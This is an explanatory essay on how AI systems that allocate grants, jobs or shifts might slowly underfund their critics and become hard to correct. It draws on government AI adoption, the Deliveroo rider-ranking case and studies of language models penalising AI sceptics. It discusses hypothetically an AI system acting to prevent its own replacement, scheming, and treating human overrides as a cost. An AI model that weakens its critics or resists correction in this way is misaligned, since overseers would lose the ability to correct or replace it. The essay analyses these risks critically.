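# Could AI systems that allocate resources entrench themselves through many small choices?

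## What the worry is, and where AI already allocates resources

An allocation system is an AI system that decides, formally or in practice, who gets money, contracts, jobs, goods or services. A system that only ranks applications decides most of them in practice if the officials who sign the decisions almost always follow the ranking. Banks have scored loan applicants by computer for decades, and employers and welfare agencies followed. More recently, governments have begun to give such work to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

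Most complaints about allocation systems concern error, or discrimination against people who share a trait such as race or postcode. A less familiar worry is that a system could weaken its own critics. Suppose it gives them slightly less than it gives everyone else, year after year, though nobody built it to do so. No single decision would look like an abuse, and perhaps none would even look like a mistake. But the critics would lose staff, publish less and bring fewer court cases. Eventually nobody who wanted to correct or replace the system would be strong enough to do it.

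Here, a critic is a person or organisation that publicly opposes, contests or seeks to limit the allocation system. Opposing the government in general is not enough.

### A ministry with 10,000 applicants

Suppose a ministry's AI system divides a yearly fund among 10,000 organisations, such as clinics, theatres, research institutes, legal-aid offices and local charities. The average grant is 100,000 in the local currency, so the fund totals 1 billion. Five hundred of the organisations have publicly criticised the system by suing over a refused grant, publishing studies of its errors, or signing a petition to scrap it. This count excludes organisations that criticised the minister only over other matters.

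Suppose all 10,000 organisations are alike in every respect that should affect a grant, but the system pays each of the 500 critics 99,000 instead of 100,000 and divides the savings equally among the rest. The critics lose 500,000 in total, or 0.05% of the fund, and each of the other 9,500 organisations gains about 53. Each critic then receives about 1,053 less than an otherwise identical non-critic, a shortfall of slightly over 1%.

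No charity would close over a shortfall of 1,053. Its director would probably not notice, because real grants differ by far more than that for ordinary reasons such as size, region and last year's results. The ministry's accountants would see nothing odd either, since the fund still adds up to 1 billion. Several more things would have to go wrong before a shortfall like this silenced anyone.

### The five links

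Some of the trouble could start with how engineers tell a system what to do. An objective is the quantity a system is built or trained to maximize. Ministries want things like healthier towns, which nobody can measure directly, so the builders use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as low cost per case or a low number of complaints. In these terms, the worry has five links.

1. Criticism comes to lower an allocation. Something in the objective, the training data or the underlying model makes an organisation's grant smaller because it criticised the system, or because of something that tends to go with criticism, such as filing appeals.
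2. The data fail to correct this. If underpaid critics went on to do visibly better work for the money, a system that learns from results might raise their grants again. The worry requires that such evidence never arrives, or that the low grants themselves make the critics look worse.
3. Separate systems lean the same way. A charity that loses 1% from the ministry can turn to a city council, a bank or a private foundation, and the loss bites much harder if the systems there mark it down too.
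4. Small shortfalls add up. A shortfall of 1% that starts afresh each year leaves a critic 1% poorer, and it never becomes 20%. For that, enough of each year's shortfall has to carry over into the next.
5. Weakened critics can no longer change the system. Poorer critics must really be less able to win in court, in parliament or in the press, and nobody else, whether an auditor, a rival supplier or an opposition party, may step in for them.

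The chain ends in entrenchment, a state in which a system has become much harder to replace or correct than it was at adoption, for reasons other than its merit. If a ministry finds a system hard to give up only because it does the job better than the clerks did, the system is not entrenched.

The claim needs all or nearly all of its links to hold. If criticism never lowers an allocation, the process doesn't start. If critics who have lost resources can still get the system changed, they have suffered an injustice, but the system remains correctable. The links in between can be weaker. An organisation with only one possible funder is exposed whether or not other systems lean the same way. Correction by the data could be slow and weak rather than absent. One large cut could also have the same effect as many small ones, though that would be a different process, and a journalist could find it.

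Chains of this kind are fragile because every link has to hold. If each link held with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. At 50%, it would hold one time in 32. These probabilities are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The links also may not be independent. For example, an objective that penalizes complaints could both lower critics' grants and lead the ministry to record the lower grants as a success. When links share a cause like this, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes the chain look less likely to hold than it is.

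### Who, if anyone, intends it

Steering is a consistent tilt in allocations for or against a group, whether or not anyone intends it. Intent means a goal of weakening critics, held by the system's owners or represented in the system itself. Three different situations could produce the same shortfall of 1,053.

The owners may be punishing their critics. For example, a minister could tell the contractor to mark down every organisation that sued, and the contractor could comply. Officials could do the same with paper files, and AI mainly adds speed and a convenient excuse. The instruction would be in an email or in the code, and a court could order the ministry to produce it.

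Or the system may be pursuing its own survival. It would then represent its replacement as an outcome to prevent, and choose grants to prevent it. AI safety researchers study this possibility under names such as power-seeking and scheming. They test for it by looking for the goal in the model's written reasoning, its internal workings, or its behaviour when it could avoid being shut down.

The remaining possibility is a bias that nobody intends. Suppose the ministry picks cost per case as its proxy. Appeals raise that cost by taking up staff time, and critics appeal more often than others, so the system learns to favour organisations that do not appeal. The minister could truthfully deny wanting to hurt anyone, and a researcher who searched the model for a plan against critics would find none because none exists. The worry about entrenchment through many small choices concerns this unintended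 bias, and the usual ways of catching a culprit are little help with it.

The line between intended and unintended steering is not always clear. Suppose an auditor shows the minister the tilt and she leaves it alone because quieter critics suit her. The owners then have something close to intent, even though the code hasn't changed. Someone who sees only the list of grants couldn't tell the difference, so a finding of steering is never enough to establish intent.

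### What governments have handed over by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates probably has the most sweeping plan. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In the same announcement he called AI a partner "to support decisions", a much weaker description, so it is unclear how much the agents will decide on their own. The government will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new standards, so an official who insisted on a slow human check might receive a lower rating.

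The first agents are more modest than the plan. In May the government launched four, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the procurement agent as one that "supports procurement teams" and streamlines sourcing, and mentions no power to award contracts. It is unclear whether the agent draws up shortlists of suppliers, which could decide much of the outcome before any human looked. At the same event Sultan Al Jaber, who heads the state oil company ADNOC, announced that the company has more than 115 agents at work in functions that include personnel, finance and procurement. Those functions affect jobs and contracts, but the number of agents doesn't show who makes the final decisions.

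Later Emirati announcements mostly describe AI as an adviser. In August the official Huda Al Hashimi summarized the principle as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making* reported that the AI adviser the government launched for the Cabinet in September is meant to support decisions and speed up the study of projects. On 25 November the Cabinet approved FedAI, which Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, describes as shared infrastructure on which ministries build and run agents without each maintaining its own. Within days 17 partners had joined, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. A common platform presumably saves money, but it could also make separate systems lean the same way,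 because agents built on it may well use the same models and data.

Russia's finance ministry is a more direct example because it divides a budget. Deputy minister Nikolai Begchin said in October 2026 that the ministry already uses AI when it reviews other departments' requests for federal spending. RIA Novosti carried the ministry's account in *Силуанов провел стратегическую сессию по применению ИИ в работе Минфина* (2026). The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, wants AI to provide a "second opinion" as well as assistance, and to be in full use across the ministry's main work by the next budget cycle. The Federal Treasury, which answers to the ministry, presented its own use of AI in procurement and an agent platform for analysing subsidies.

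Formally, all of this is advice. Siluanov has called it premature to let AI take over budget preparation entirely. In Life.ru's summary of his view (*ИИ уже работает в Минфине*, 2026), neural networks can help with calculations and requests but cannot make all the decisions themselves. The details of the pilot projects are less reassuring. Olga Borisova, an economist at the government's Financial University, described three of them to the journalist Голубничая (2026) in *От тестов к практике*. In one, an agent makes the first check of departments' spending requests, and a specialist keeps the right to decide in non-standard situations. Another forecasts revenue. The third will screen requests for extra money by looking for duplicates, comparing each proposal with measures already in force and analysing the history of earlier requests.

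Borisova does not quite say who decides the standard cases. If the specialist reads every file, the agent is an assistant, but if the specialist simply signs whatever has passed the agent's check, the agent in practice decides routine requests and the ministry has a full allocation system. The applicants are government departments, which have less reason than a charity or a newspaper to criticize the software publicly.

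The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). In 35 of 36 countries, the government uses AI for at least one kind of work, most often for internal processes (31 countries) and public services (27). Only 13 use it to support policymaking. Governments most often use generative AI, the kind that writes text, to help civil servants draft text and find information. The OECD interprets the results as showing that governments put productivity ahead of automated decisions.

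The survey's procurement examples fit that. In South Korea, a system drafts requests for proposals from records of past purchases and has cut preparation time by 70%. In Brazil, a system called Alice scans public purchases for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it scanned nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits. Neither system chooses who wins a contract. The survey also covers the checks that governments place on their own AI, which are limited. Of the 36 countries, 11 audit systems after deployment and eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

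The survey behind these figures covers 2023 and 2024, before agents had spread, and leaves out the United States and Germany. By September 2026, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, was describing a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act, where a person sets the goal and the boundaries and the system works out the steps. The group's members, who come from several governments and do not write for the OECD officially, think that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. People now propose allocation tasks for agents too. The World Economic Forum (2026) names issuing permits and assessing eligibility, which determines who gets a benefit, among the workflows that matter for agents in government.

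No country runs its whole economy like this, and whether AI could plan one is a separate dispute. Even the Emirati target covers only half of the government's own operations and no private trade. A single system dividing the money, as in the ministry with 10,000 applicants, goes a step beyond anything these governments have announced in detail. The Russian check on spending requests comes nearest, and the Emirati agents may divide money this way by 2028 if "autonomous execution and decision-making" means what it appears to mean.

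## How an objective can count criticism as a cost

The first step in the chain, in which criticism lowers an allocation, could start simply because a ministry wants to save staff time. Suppose the ministry tells its system to score each application by the grant's expected results minus the cost of handling the applicant. This instruction is reasonable, since ignoring handling costs would waste public money.

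The system has to estimate both parts from old files. For results it might use patients treated or cases closed, converted into money. Handling cost covers the hours that staff spend on forms, visits and appeals. Suppose an appeal costs the ministry 4,000, and that in a typical year 30% of critics appeal against their grant, compared with 5% of other organisations. Take a critic and a non-critic whose work the ministry values equally, at 100,200:

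| | Critic | Non-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results | 100,200 | 100,200 |
| Chance of an appeal | 30% | 5% |
| Expected cost of appeals | 1,200 | 200 |
| Score | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The critic's score is 1,000 lower, which is 1% of an average grant. If the ministry pays in proportion to the score, the critic also receives about 1,000 less, nearly the same shortfall as in the 10,000-applicant example.

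Nobody told the system about criticism, and its arithmetic is correct, because critics do cost this ministry more on average. But seven in ten critics don't appeal in a given year, and they lose out because of the three who do. The objective also counts the cost of an appeal but not the benefit. If a clinic appeals because the ministry got its patient numbers wrong, and wins, the appeal has corrected an error, but the clinic and others like it will still look more expensive next time.

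The figures are only illustrative. The shortfall equals the cost of an appeal times the difference in appeal rates, so if critics appealed 10% of the time instead of 30%, the shortfall would be 200. If they still appealed 30% of the time but each appeal went to court and cost 40,000, the shortfall would be 10,000, which any director would notice.

The effect on critics also depends on the rule that turns scores into money. Suppose the fund pays a fixed grant to everyone above a cut-off, critics' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000, and half of critics would pass if the system ignored handling costs. Taking 1,000 off every critic's score for those costs lowers the share that passes from 50% to 46%. One in 25 critics loses a whole grant while the rest lose nothing, and critics as a group lose 8% of the money they would have received.

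### Why deleting the "critic" field does not help

A ministry that discovered the bias would probably start by deleting any field that marks an organisation as a critic. But the system may never have had such a field, because it only needs to predict appeals. It can do that from many other fields, such as past appeals, letters from solicitors, or the type of organisation if legal-aid offices appeal more often than theatres.

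Suppose the files record whether an organisation employs a lawyer, and that 80% of critics do but only 10% of non-critics. Suppose too that having a lawyer does not itself affect whether an organisation appeals. The 10,000 applicants then include 400 critics and 950 non-critics with lawyers. About 12.4% of these organisations appeal, against 5.3% of those without lawyers, so the system adds about 285 to the expected cost of any organisation that has one. This one crude field gives critics an average shortfall of about 200, which restores a fifth of the original 1,000, and several fields together could restore nearly all of it. The 950 non-critics with lawyers also lose money.

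*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls this proxy discrimination and points to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Officially, SyRI did not process ethnicity or gender, but it did use place of residence, household size and welfare benefits. People in neighbourhoods labelled "high-risk" were much more likely to get a bad risk profile. The paper also describes a hypothetical future welfare system in which withholding support from a vulnerable group registers as the "optimal" action because it saves effort and cost. The people SyRI disadvantaged were poor or had a migrant background, but the statistics work the same way for any group that can be picked out from the fields a system does use.

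Other repairs work better. The ministry could pay for appeals out of a separate budget and leave them out of the score, though the score would then ignore a real expense. Or its engineers could keep the critic field while fitting the model, then score every applicant as a non-critic. In the example with lawyers, this removes the shortfall entirely because the model no longer uses lawyers as a proxy for criticism. But the ministry would have to keep a list of its critics, and many of them would find that more alarming than losing 1%.

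### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

An Italian court found that protesters had lost work because of a ranking with no field for protest. On 31 December 2020, the labour section of the Tribunale di Bologna ruled on how Deliveroo Italy, the food-delivery company, had allocated shifts among its riders. Three local unions from the CGIL confederation had sued a year earlier. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) describes the decision as the first in Italy, and probably in Europe, on algorithmic discrimination.

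Every Monday Deliveroo opened its booking calendar for the following week. The 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00, and everyone else could book what was left from 17:00. The statistics measured reliability and participation. A rider's reliability fell if he booked a session, did not cancel it and failed to log in within the first 15 minutes. His participation depended on how often he was available at the busiest times, from 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. To log in, he had to be inside the delivery zone, which the app checked by tracking his location.

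A small change in these statistics could deprive a rider of most of his work. Antonio Prisco, who testified for the unions, told the Tribunale di Bologna that he could book as many as 40 hours in the first group, between 13 and 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. One July, late cancellations lowered his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. The booking times worked like the cut-off in the ministry's fund, because a slightly worse score could lead to a much larger loss.

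A rider who went on strike during a booked shift lost points, just as a rider who overslept did. Deliveroo replied that riders could cancel beforehand, or log in and deliver nothing, and that the booking system was optional. The Tribunale di Bologna rejected these arguments. Cancelling early would let the company find replacements and make the strike pointless, while logging in meant turning up at the workplace. Riders could log in without booking only if a session was still free, and Prisco said he had never managed it.

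Deliveroo acknowledged that it did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider had missed a session. The unions called this blindness, and the judge, Chiara Zompì, objected to it because the ranking treated a strike, an illness or a sick child like a trivial excuse. This apparently neutral rule put strikers at a particular disadvantage, which Italian law classes as indirect discrimination. Under the case law she cited, the employer's intent makes no difference. Deliveroo could also have made exceptions, since its own witness said that staff could restore a rider's statistics after an accident that stopped him working or a technical failure of the site. Zompì concluded that the company had deliberately chosen not to do the same for strikers.

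The unions alleged that Deliveroo had introduced the priority system just as riders began to organise strikes in 2017 and 2018. The judge could rule without deciding whether the strikes were the reason for it. Lawyers still disagree about how to classify the case. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell’ordinamento italiano*, treats it as direct discrimination on union grounds.

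Deliveroo also hurt its case by never explaining exactly how it calculated the statistics. Purificato (2021) notes in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo’s algorithm* that anti-discrimination law eases claimants' burden of proof. The unions only had to present facts that suggested discrimination, and the company then had to disprove it.

Deliveroo had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020, so the Tribunale di Bologna had no ongoing practice to halt. It ordered the company to publish the ruling on its website and in the platform's FAQ, and to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. It also awarded the unions €50,000 in damages, plus legal costs. The judge reasoned that conduct like this can weaken a union's ability to represent workers, which harms the union as well as the riders. Lomas, in *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, quotes a Deliveroo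 spokesperson who called the system a "historic optional booking model" that the company no longer used anywhere.

The case is good evidence that a ranking can penalise opposition even if it has no field that records opposition. It is weaker evidence for entrenchment through many small choices. The court relied on documents and testimony and did not measure how many hours strikers lost compared with similar riders. The penalty was also large and visible. Riders knew their statistics, and a union official testified that this made them reluctant to strike. A strike may also be about pay, so strikers are not always critics of the allocation system. The unions won within about a year, so the ranking had not left them too weak to challenge it.

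Riders elsewhere in the EU should eventually find such rankings easier to contest. The Platform Work Directive includes rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, and member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Italy's decree took effect that day, as Sky TG24 reported in *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that only Slovakia and Estonia had also adopted the required laws. But every human review takes staff time. If a platform's objective counts that time as a cost, workers who use their new rights will look more expensive than those who don't.

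### What happens to things the objective leaves out

Deliveroo's ranking left out the reasons for an absence. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically what happens when an objective leaves out something that people value. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. A machine pursues a proxy that counts only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value.

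Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be comfortable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which people's utility ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the designers chose to count. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must also be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose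 designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls as the system keeps sacrificing diversity and well-being.

The paper does not discuss critics, and its theorems have only limited implications for the ministry. The ministry counts the patients treated by a clinic that criticises the system, so the clinic's grant doesn't fall to the minimum. But the objective omits the value of the criticism itself, such as the errors it exposes. An optimiser would therefore cut any spending that supports only criticism, for example a legal-aid office's work on test cases, to some legal minimum. A non-critic whose work was equally hard to measure would fare no better. This omission can explain why scrutiny in general is underfunded, but a critic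 would receive less than an otherwise identical non-critic only if the objective included something like the handling cost, which gives criticism a negative weight.

The theorems also assume a machine that pursues one fixed proxy without limit, and they don't establish how quickly outcomes get worse. A ministry that changes its criteria every few years may never get near the floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep the outcome improving, up to a point, if people update the proxy to count whatever they currently care about most. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't hinder them from revising the proxy. Ministry officials learn that a revision is due partly through lawsuits and critical studies, so a system that cut off money for these would also make revision less effective. More generally,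 a system that is certain of its objective and expects no benefit from correction has reason to treat any human override as a cost, whereas one that is unsure of its objective may prefer to keep the override, as Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable*.

### When complaining pays

Organisations often appeal because they got too little, but the handling-cost calculation treats a critic's chance of appealing as fixed. A system could learn that critics are less likely to appeal when they get more, and its objective would then favour giving them more.

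Suppose the fund is fixed and an extra 1,000 would do equally good work at a critic or at a quiet organisation. Moving 1,000 from the quiet organisation to the critic then does not change the results. If the move lowers the critic's chance of appealing by two percentage points, it saves the ministry 80 on average. If it also raises the quiet organisation's chance by 0.3 points, that costs 12, leaving a net saving of 68. The system would keep moving money until a further transfer saved nothing. The critic would end up with the larger grant even if it still appealed more often. This calculation depends on how much the chance of an appeal changes with the grant, and not on the 30% appeal rate that produced the whole shortfall in the earlier calculation.

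A heavier penalty for complaints strengthens the effect. If the ministry judges its system mainly by the number of complaints, paying far more than 4,000 to prevent one could improve the system's score. Similarly, a call centre may give a refund to a customer who refuses to hang up. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the proxy now includes the contentment of people who complain but still omits the unhappiness of those who stay quiet.

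Critics lose out if the system predicts handling costs from an applicant's characteristics and deducts them. They also lose out if rejected organisations stop generating these costs because they give up or have no right of appeal. Critics gain if complaints count heavily, low grants provoke them, and the system can learn that larger grants prevent them. Simple scoring systems probably penalise critics, because old files show who appealed but rarely whether the same organisation would have appealed after a larger grant. A system has to try different amounts or reason about how people will react to find that out, and AI agents are better able to do both than simple scoring systems.

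The system could buy off only some critics. A theatre that complains about its own grant may well go quiet once the grant is bigger, but a research institute that has published a study of the system's errors is unlikely to withdraw it for an extra 1,000. The ministry may not record the study as a complaint, in which case the institute gains nothing and can still lose money through a field such as its past appeals. A system like this would favour organisations that want more money over those that want the system changed. Critics who were bought off would be richer, but the ministry would still hear fewer objections.

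## How language models treat people who are sceptical of AI

Even if a ministry leaves handling costs out of its objective, it could still pay its critics less, because the model that reads the applications may itself be biased. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text, and their makers then train them to give helpful answers. If they pick up a tendency to score people lower for doubting AI, every ministry and employer that uses them to read applications will get that tendency too, even if none of them intended it.

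Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested for this tendency in hiring, then simulated its possible effects on company boards. They started with 2,484 real résumés in 24 job categories and kept the 566 that had a self-introduction of reasonable length and did not mention AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote each self-introduction in four versions without changing the facts. The trusting candidate expressed confidence in AI and wanted more of it. The sceptical candidate knew AI well but insisted on checking its output and leaving decisions to people. The neutral candidate used AI for drafting and analysis without taking sides, and the fourth version did not mention AI. All four had the same professional tone, so a screener could not mark the sceptic down merely for sounding hostile.

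Seven language models then acted as screeners, each comparing two versions of the same person's résumé and picking the stronger. They saw every pair in both orders because models often favour whichever text comes first. A version's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Zero means no preference, and if there are no ties, 50 means the version won three times out of four.

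| Screening model | Trusting over neutral | Trusting over sceptical | Neutral over sceptical | No mention of AI over sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 51 | 46 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 79 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 55 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 56 | 81 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2 | 45 | 72 | 62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 53 | 72 | 21 |

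Every model marked the sceptic down in every comparison, though by very different amounts. The effect of trusting AI was much less consistent. GPT-4o clearly preferred the trusting candidate to the neutral one, Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral one, and the other models showed weaker preferences. An applicant therefore loses a lot by doubting AI and gains little by praising it instead of just using it. The penalty for scepticism was no smaller in newer models. It grew slightly from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalised sceptics far more than the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku did.

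Some of this preference may be reasonable, since an employer adopting AI may want staff who are keen to use it. Mao and colleagues accept that not every such preference is unfair. But GPT-4o favoured candidates who mentioned AI even for jobs as chefs and fitness instructors, where an interest in AI can hardly matter much.

The models may also have been reacting to caution in general. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that AI referees gave scientific papers lower scores when the key claims were reworded cautiously, while neutral and bold versions scored about the same as the originals. If the same reaction explains the résumé results, anyone who writes cautiously would be penalised, and a critic of AI who writes boldly might not be.

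### When the candidates differ

Employers choose between different people, so Mao and colleagues also compared pairs of candidates from the same job category. They ran each pair twice, swapping which of the two was the sceptic. If the same person won both times, they counted the pair as a tie, because the attitude had made no difference.

The penalty for sceptics shrank, with the median score for neutral over sceptical candidates falling from 72 to 5. Only Claude 3 Haiku, at 17, was above 7. Against candidates who did not mention AI, the sceptics' disadvantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.3, and the lowest of these scores could easily be due to chance. Mao and colleagues conclude that real differences in qualification matter far more than attitude to AI.

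They are right about any single job, but the worry about entrenchment concerns effects of this size. A score of 5 means that sceptics win about 47.5% of their contests with neutral candidates of equal average quality, or 5% fewer than they would without the bias. Nobody could detect this shortfall in one vacancy, but it is five times the 1% shortfall in the example of the ministry with 10,000 applicants.

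### Boards without sceptics

The second phase of the study simulated organisations that had already filled up with one kind of person. GPT-4o played all five members of each board, and instructions like those behind the résumés gave every member of a board the same attitude. Some proposals would hand executive decisions to AI agents, and others were ordinary changes to operations. About half of all the proposals had one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or sums that did not add up. The boards voted on 154 proposals, made up of 77 texts that each board saw twice, once presented as the work of a person and once as the work of AI.

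| Board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed: handing decisions to AI | Flawed: ordinary operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 16.7% |

The most worrying result came from the neutral boards, which approved 77% of the flawed proposals despite having no enthusiasts. That was 62 percentage points more than the sceptical boards approved. Replacing the neutral members with trusting ones added less than 10 points. In this simulation, then, an organisation loses most of its scrutiny when its sceptics leave, whether or not enthusiasts replace them. The résumé screeners also favoured neutral candidates over sceptical ones, which is how an organisation could end up with a neutral board.

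The instructions explain part of this result. Sceptical members were told to advocate manual verification and treat human oversight as non-negotiable, while trusting members were told that human judgment is often slow, inconsistent or biased. A model told to check things will presumably find more mistakes. The sceptical boards still approved 95% of the sound proposals to hand decisions to AI, so they did not simply reject whatever their instructions warned against. But real sceptics might turn down good proposals too, or miss an arithmetic error as often as anyone else.

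Real boards also mix people with different views, and one sceptic on a board of five might point out a flaw that the other four missed. In the simulation, GPT-4o wrote the proposals, checked them, advised the boards and cast the votes, with no people taking part. Another model might therefore have given quite different percentages.

The résumé results are even weaker evidence that boards would end up with no sceptics. If each job went to the winner of one head-to-head comparison between different candidates, with the median score of 5, an applicant pool with 20% sceptics would produce a workforce with about 19%.

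### A fix that left sceptics behind

Mao and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing the screener's instructions. The obvious way is to tell the model to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless it is evidence of competence. Their own method, Merit-Attitude Factorization, makes the screener give separate scores for skills, impact and professionalism, and record the candidate's attitude to AI in a field of its own. The final score is the average of the three merit scores and leaves the attitude out. The results for GPT-4o, comparing versions of the same person's résumé, were mixed:

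| Preference | Original instructions | Told to ignore attitude | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting over no mention of AI | 81 | 4 | 14 |
| Neutral over no mention of AI | 81 | 74 | 50 |
| Trusting over sceptical | 81 | 59 | 54 |
| Neutral over sceptical | 79 | 92 | 78 |
| No mention of AI over sceptical | 13 | 82 | 63 |

Separate scores removed most of the advantage that trusting candidates had over those who did not mention AI. They barely helped sceptics against neutral candidates, and they made sceptics do much worse against candidates who did not mention AI. Simply telling the model to ignore attitudes was even worse for sceptics. On Gemini 3 Flash, separate scores reduced the neutral candidate's lead over the sceptic from 81 to 69 but raised the lead of the candidate who did not mention AI from 58 to 80.

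Mao and colleagues suggest that what a candidate writes about human oversight can show both an attitude and a skill, so a screener that ignores the whole passage as attitude also ignores evidence of the skill. Whatever the cause, an employer who checked only whether AI enthusiasts had lost their advantage would wrongly conclude that the fix had worked.

### Overrating AI as a subject

A model could also overrate AI, whatever the applicant thinks of it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models, including mid-2026 commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When asked for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas, the models included AI in 75% of their lists and usually put it first. This may be good advice, and there is no correct list to compare it with, so the researchers then asked questions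 with known answers.

One of these was pay. From US Department of Labor records, Trabelsi and colleagues took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 others matched by occupation, industry, state, year and wage level. The models overestimated the standard wage by 11% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the rest. The researchers then swapped the job titles in 495 matched pairs and left every other detail alone. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The AI jobs in these pairs did have a higher standard wage, but only by 2.7%.

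They also asked the models how many degrees and certificates particular US programmes award in a year. Relative to the true numbers, the models overestimated awards from AI programmes by 28% more than awards from similar programmes in neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. The gap was 15% among programmes with a record from the year before, so a lack of information may explain part of the overall gap. The estimates were of how many students finish, so they don't show that the models rate AI courses as better.

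All 11 models leaned the same way on both wages and degrees. A ministry that used one of them to forecast demand for training would probably spend too much on AI courses, at the expense of all others. This would not disadvantage critics of AI in particular. A research institute that studies errors in AI might even benefit from having "AI" in its name, but be penalised for the doubts it expressed in its application.

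### Favouring text that models wrote

Critics of AI could also lose out on funding because they write their own applications. They are presumably less likely to use a chatbot to draft a grant proposal, and language models tend to favour text that language models wrote.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to recommend. They did the same with scientific abstracts and film plots. The models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. People who did not know the source chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time, so better writing cannot easily explain the models' choices. But the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

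Language models may favour model-written text in general, rather than each favouring its own. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that models chose their own text only about two percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, a difference that could be due to chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest, but the calculations use the original public data. If models do share this preference, a critic who writes without AI would also be at a disadvantage with a funder that uses another company's model.

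In hiring, models can strongly prefer their own writing to a person's. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Models wrote new summaries for the résumés, then compared them with the originals. After adjusting for measurable differences in the writing, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. At the top of that range, a model chooses its own summary 91 times out of 100. Results were mixed when models compared their summaries with those of other models, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

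Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in which ten candidates competed for four interviews, five with summaries written by humans and five with summaries written by the screening model. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation. This bias was easier to reduce than the penalty for sceptics. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the text cut its preference from 82 to 61 points, and adding two small models with little bias, which could outvote it, cut the preference to 30.

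The head-to-head comparisons exaggerate the problem, because the models saw only the two summaries. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found much smaller effects when the models screening applications also saw a CV. They had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models, some of them from 2026, score the letters from 1 to 10. The most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above average when the screener saw only the letter, but 0.12 points above when it also saw the CV. Most models still scored their own letters slightly higher, by at most 0.22 points.

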